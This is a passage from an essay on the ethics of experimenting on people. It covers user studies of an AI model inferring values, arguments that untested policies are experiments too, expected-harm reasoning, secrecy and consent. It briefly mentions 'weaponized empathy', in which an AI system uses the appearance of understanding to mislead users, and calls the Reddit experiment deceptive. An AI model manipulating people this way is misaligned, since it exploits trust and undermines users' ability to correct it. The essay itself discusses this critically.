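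The model's predictions agreed moderately well with participants' own answers, but it overestimated how much they valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Participants liked seeing themselves from outside and noticing new connections. They objected when the model made too much of a passing remark, missed cultural nuance or stereotyped them. They accepted its imitations of them most readily when it matched both what they would have said and how strongly they would have said it.

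By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. That shows how convincing the model was, but only the questionnaire tests how accurate it was. The difference matters because a user who feels understood may stop correcting mistakes. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses the appearance of understanding to mislead people, and the Reddit experiment came close to that. Unlike the Reddit users, though, these participants were shown the evidence for each conclusion, which gave them something specific to dispute.

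### The claim that an untested policy is an experiment too

Meyer and colleagues argue that a company or hospital that imposes an untested policy on everyone is also experimenting, but without a control group, so it exposes people to the same unknown effects and learns less from them. Pearson Education, for example, angered people by randomly assigning schools to software with or without encouraging messages. Students who got no encouragement attempted more problems. If Pearson had trusted its instincts and added the messages for everyone, probably nobody would have complained, and the students would have had worse software. Meyer made a similar point about Facebook in Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*. She wrote that launching the platform changed how people express themselves, with unknown effects on their well-being, yet nobody called for a federal investigation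 of the launch. Meyer goes further in her 2019 slides, *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, arguing that such organizations often have a duty to experiment.

The argument is convincing when the organization has no idea which option is better. In that case, someone who gets option A in a test is no worse off than someone who gets it because everybody does. By the same argument, a care home that wakes all its residents at five and has never checked whether this suits them can't defend the routine by saying that it doesn't experiment on people.

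The argument is weaker when the organization has a best guess. Suppose a company is 70% sure that its 1,000 users would be better off with A than with B. If it gives everyone A, the expected number of users with the worse option is 300, though the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000. If it gives A to half of them and B to the other half, exactly 500 will have the worse option. If the test settles the question in a month, testing does better in total by the end of the second month, with 500 user-months on the worse option instead of an expected 600. But a user assigned to B has to stay for a third month before she can expect to have gained from the test. Until then, she can expect to be worse off because the company gave her the option it thought was worse for her in order to learn, which it would not do to anyone if it gave everyone A.

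Secrecy is another difference. Users can see a policy that applies to everyone, discuss it and protest, but in a hidden test each user sees only one version and doesn't know there is anything to protest. A company can remove this difference by announcing its tests, so the objection applies only to secret experiments.

An organization can often learn from an untested policy without randomizing anyone. It can record what happens, ask people what they think of it, and promise to change the policy if they dislike it. This gives weaker evidence about the policy's effects than a randomized test, but people's answers may be enough when the question is what they want.

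### What people accept and what is permissible

The surveys measure what people find appropriate, which doesn't settle what an agent may do to them. People can accept things that wrong them. Most participants approved of policies that somebody imposed on patients or employees without asking them, and users accept terms of service they haven't read. The Reddit experiment would still have been deceptive if no user had minded. People can also object to things that wrong nobody, for example because the word "experiment" makes them think of mad scientists.

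People's opinions still matter in deciding how to proceed. If a quarter of people object to a test of two harmless options, a company can't assume its own users won't mind, so it has a reason to tell them about the test and let them decline. A majority's approval also doesn't count as consent from everyone else, so when 72% of people choose an experiment for somebody else's household, that household still hasn't agreed to it.

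To make experiments more acceptable, Rethinking Clinical Trials suggests telling patients honestly that nobody knows which option is better and asking whether they will help find out. This would also be more respectful. It may not persuade everyone, since Vogt and colleagues report that many people object to such experiments even when researchers will ask for consent. The care-home assistant couldn't say quite the same thing, because it does have a best guess. It would have to tell the resident that it thinks she would rather sleep, that it isn't sure, and that it would like to try one morning at breakfast. If she refuses, it should accept that, however many other people would have agreed.
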